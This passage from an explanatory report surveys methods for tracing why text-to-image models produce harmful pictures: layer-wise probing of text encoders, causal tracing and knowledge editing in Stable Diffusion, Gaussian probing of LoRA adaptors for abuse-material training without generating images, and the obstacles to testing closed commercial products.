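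The failures are more useful for diagnosis. Of the simple prompts about coloured objects or physical relations that failed at the encoder's last layer, about 80% had given a correct picture at an earlier layer. The backbone could therefore draw these scenes, but the encoder's later layers had lost or altered information the backbone needed.

Toker and colleagues also examined failures on prompts with two coloured objects. In 70% of Stable Diffusion's failures and 40% of DeepFloyd's, at least one object did not appear in the right colour at any layer. For "a black bird and a green bear", for example, the bear was always black, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. In the remaining failures, each object appeared in the right colour at some layer, but the encoder failed to combine them.

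The same method could help find the cause of a harmful image. If images from early layers showed an innocent scene and those from later layers added violence, the encoder's processing of the prompt would be a likely cause. If a string produced violence from the earliest readable layer onward, its individual tokens would probably be responsible. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the backbone was never trained on vectors from intermediate layers and might draw them badly.

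Toker and colleagues did not test harmful prompts, and their method only partly applies to current models. FLUX still has a T5 encoder whose layers a tester could examine, but the backbone keeps changing the text vectors after that. A multimodal language model may have no separate encoder to stop partway through.

### Causal tracing

DAAM and Diffusion Lens let a tester observe what a model does with a prompt. Causal tracing instead damages the prompt's representation and looks for the part of the network that can repair the picture. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to Stable Diffusion in three runs:

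- The clean run generates a picture normally, and the program saves the activations of every layer.
- The corrupted run adds random noise to the vector for an important word, such as an artist's name, so the picture no longer matches the prompt.
- The restored run repeats the corrupted one but copies a single layer's activations from the clean run.

If the picture matches the prompt again, that layer can carry the missing information. The researchers measured the match with CLIP similarity:

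effect of a layer = similarity to the caption with the layer restored − similarity without it

The layers that could repair the picture when restored were spread across the backbone and differed between objects, styles, colours and actions. In the text encoder, restoring a layer had a strong effect in only one place, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject's name.

Edits to the model supported the finding about the encoder. Changing the first self-attention layer removed styles and objects, while the same edit in the other 11 layers did not. The researchers also changed this layer to make "the President of the United States" produce images of Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. After the edit, the images' similarity to a caption naming Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29, and their similarity to one naming Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23.

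The first layer may only connect the words to a face that the backbone can already draw, without storing what Biden looks like. The probes of erased models showed that other inputs can still produce a concept after such a connection is broken. CLIP also scored the pictures, so the scores could share errors with Stable Diffusion's own encoder.

The result also depends on the encoder. In their 2024 follow-up, Basu and colleagues found the same single point in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. About 5% of SDXL's backbone layers could restore the picture, while no point in DeepFloyd's backbone had a strong effect. They therefore turned to exchanging embeddings in selected layers.

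To find the cause of a harmful image, a tester could run the model on a harmless paraphrase of the prompt, copy the activations into the harmful run one layer at a time, and note which layers make the image harmless. If a layer in the text encoder does, the cause is probably how the encoder represents the prompt. If no single layer makes a difference, the cause could still be spread across several.

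### Testing a fine-tuned model without generating a picture

Sometimes changes to the model matter more than the prompt. Many people customise open models with LoRA adaptors, which are small sets of extra weights trained on a chosen kind of picture. Websites host huge numbers of them, and some people train them to produce child sexual abuse material. Auditors can't check for this by generating pictures, because even attempting to generate such material is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

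Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, propose a test called Gaussian probing, which they presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. They give the adapted model random noise latents and no written prompt, then record the activations at selected layers over 30 steps. The program averages the results and never decodes a picture:

adaptor's signature = average activation over all noise latents and steps

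A linear classifier then learns to separate the signatures of harmful and harmless adaptors. Every model gets the same kind of noise, so differences between signatures should reflect how each adaptor changes the model's computation.

To test Gaussian probing, the researchers trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography for each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, varying the training settings. Gaussian probing separated the two groups almost perfectly. The task was harder on datasets that weren't used to train the classifier, and a rival method that uses the adaptor's weights directly did better on two of the three models. But the rival method also distinguished harmless datasets from each other, so it was partly detecting differences between datasets instead of sexual content. When the researchers rescaled the weights of adaptors from the website CivitAI,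 the rival method's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.92 to 0.94.

Gaussian probing identified all the tested adaptors made for abuse material, 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX. Authorised organisations held these adaptors, and the researchers never possessed them. Zewe, writing for MIT News, calls the result 100 percent accuracy, but that figure covers only the harmful adaptors. On FLUX, the test also wrongly flagged 4.2% of the ordinary adaptors. At that rate, 100,000 ordinary uploads would produce about 4,200 false alarms for people to review.

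The samples are also small. A test that misses 15% of harmful adaptors would still catch all 18 about one time in 20. The FLUX result is even less certain because the researchers could use only four noise latents per adaptor, compared with 512 for the other models.

Some of the apparent errors may be correct. The test flagged between 2% and 4% of adult adaptors on some models, and Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that the adaptors' creators may have included abuse material in the training pictures. The labels for ordinary and adult adaptors are also unreliable, because they depend partly on what creators declare and on how a classifier labels sample pictures.

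The method detects only direct training on harmful pictures. It doesn't cover harm that arises when users combine several adaptors or merge models, and the researchers have not yet shown that it works on base models. A positive result doesn't prove what caused a particular picture, but it makes compliance a more likely cause, because a model trained to produce something will usually produce it when asked.

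### What closed products hide

In 2022, Tang and colleagues complained that companies had restricted access to models such as DALL-E 2 so tightly that even testing them from outside was difficult. Anyone can now use many commercial image generators, but most of the tests above remain impossible on a product that does not expose its seeds, embeddings and activations.

Without the seed, a tester can't change one word of the prompt and hold everything else fixed. The tester can still compare how often each version of the prompt produces harmful images, but this takes more pictures. To detect a drop from 60% to 45% four times out of five, a tester would need about 170 pictures from each version.

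Prompt rewriting causes a bigger problem. In the umbrella example, a product might expand "nobody needs shade" into a description of a beach with folded umbrellas before the generator receives it. The generator would then be following the rewritten prompt, and the misreading would have happened during rewriting. Someone who can't see the rewritten prompt couldn't distinguish this from a generator misreading the original. Testing with an empty prompt may not help either, because the product could reject it or replace it with another prompt.

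Filters distort the counts as well. If a product blocks most of its harmful pictures, the tester sees only those that got through. A rewording that seems to make the generator safer may only have led the filter to block more pictures, so the tester needs to count refusals separately. The product may also change during the test, as ChatGPT did after the BBC contacted OpenAI.

An outside tester can still repeat each prompt many times, vary the wording and ask people what they would expect to see. The results can be good evidence that the product as a whole complied with a harmful request. They are much less useful for telling a misreading from latent exploitation, or for finding the component at fault. The company could run all five tests itself if it had kept the seed, the settings and the rewritten prompt for each picture.
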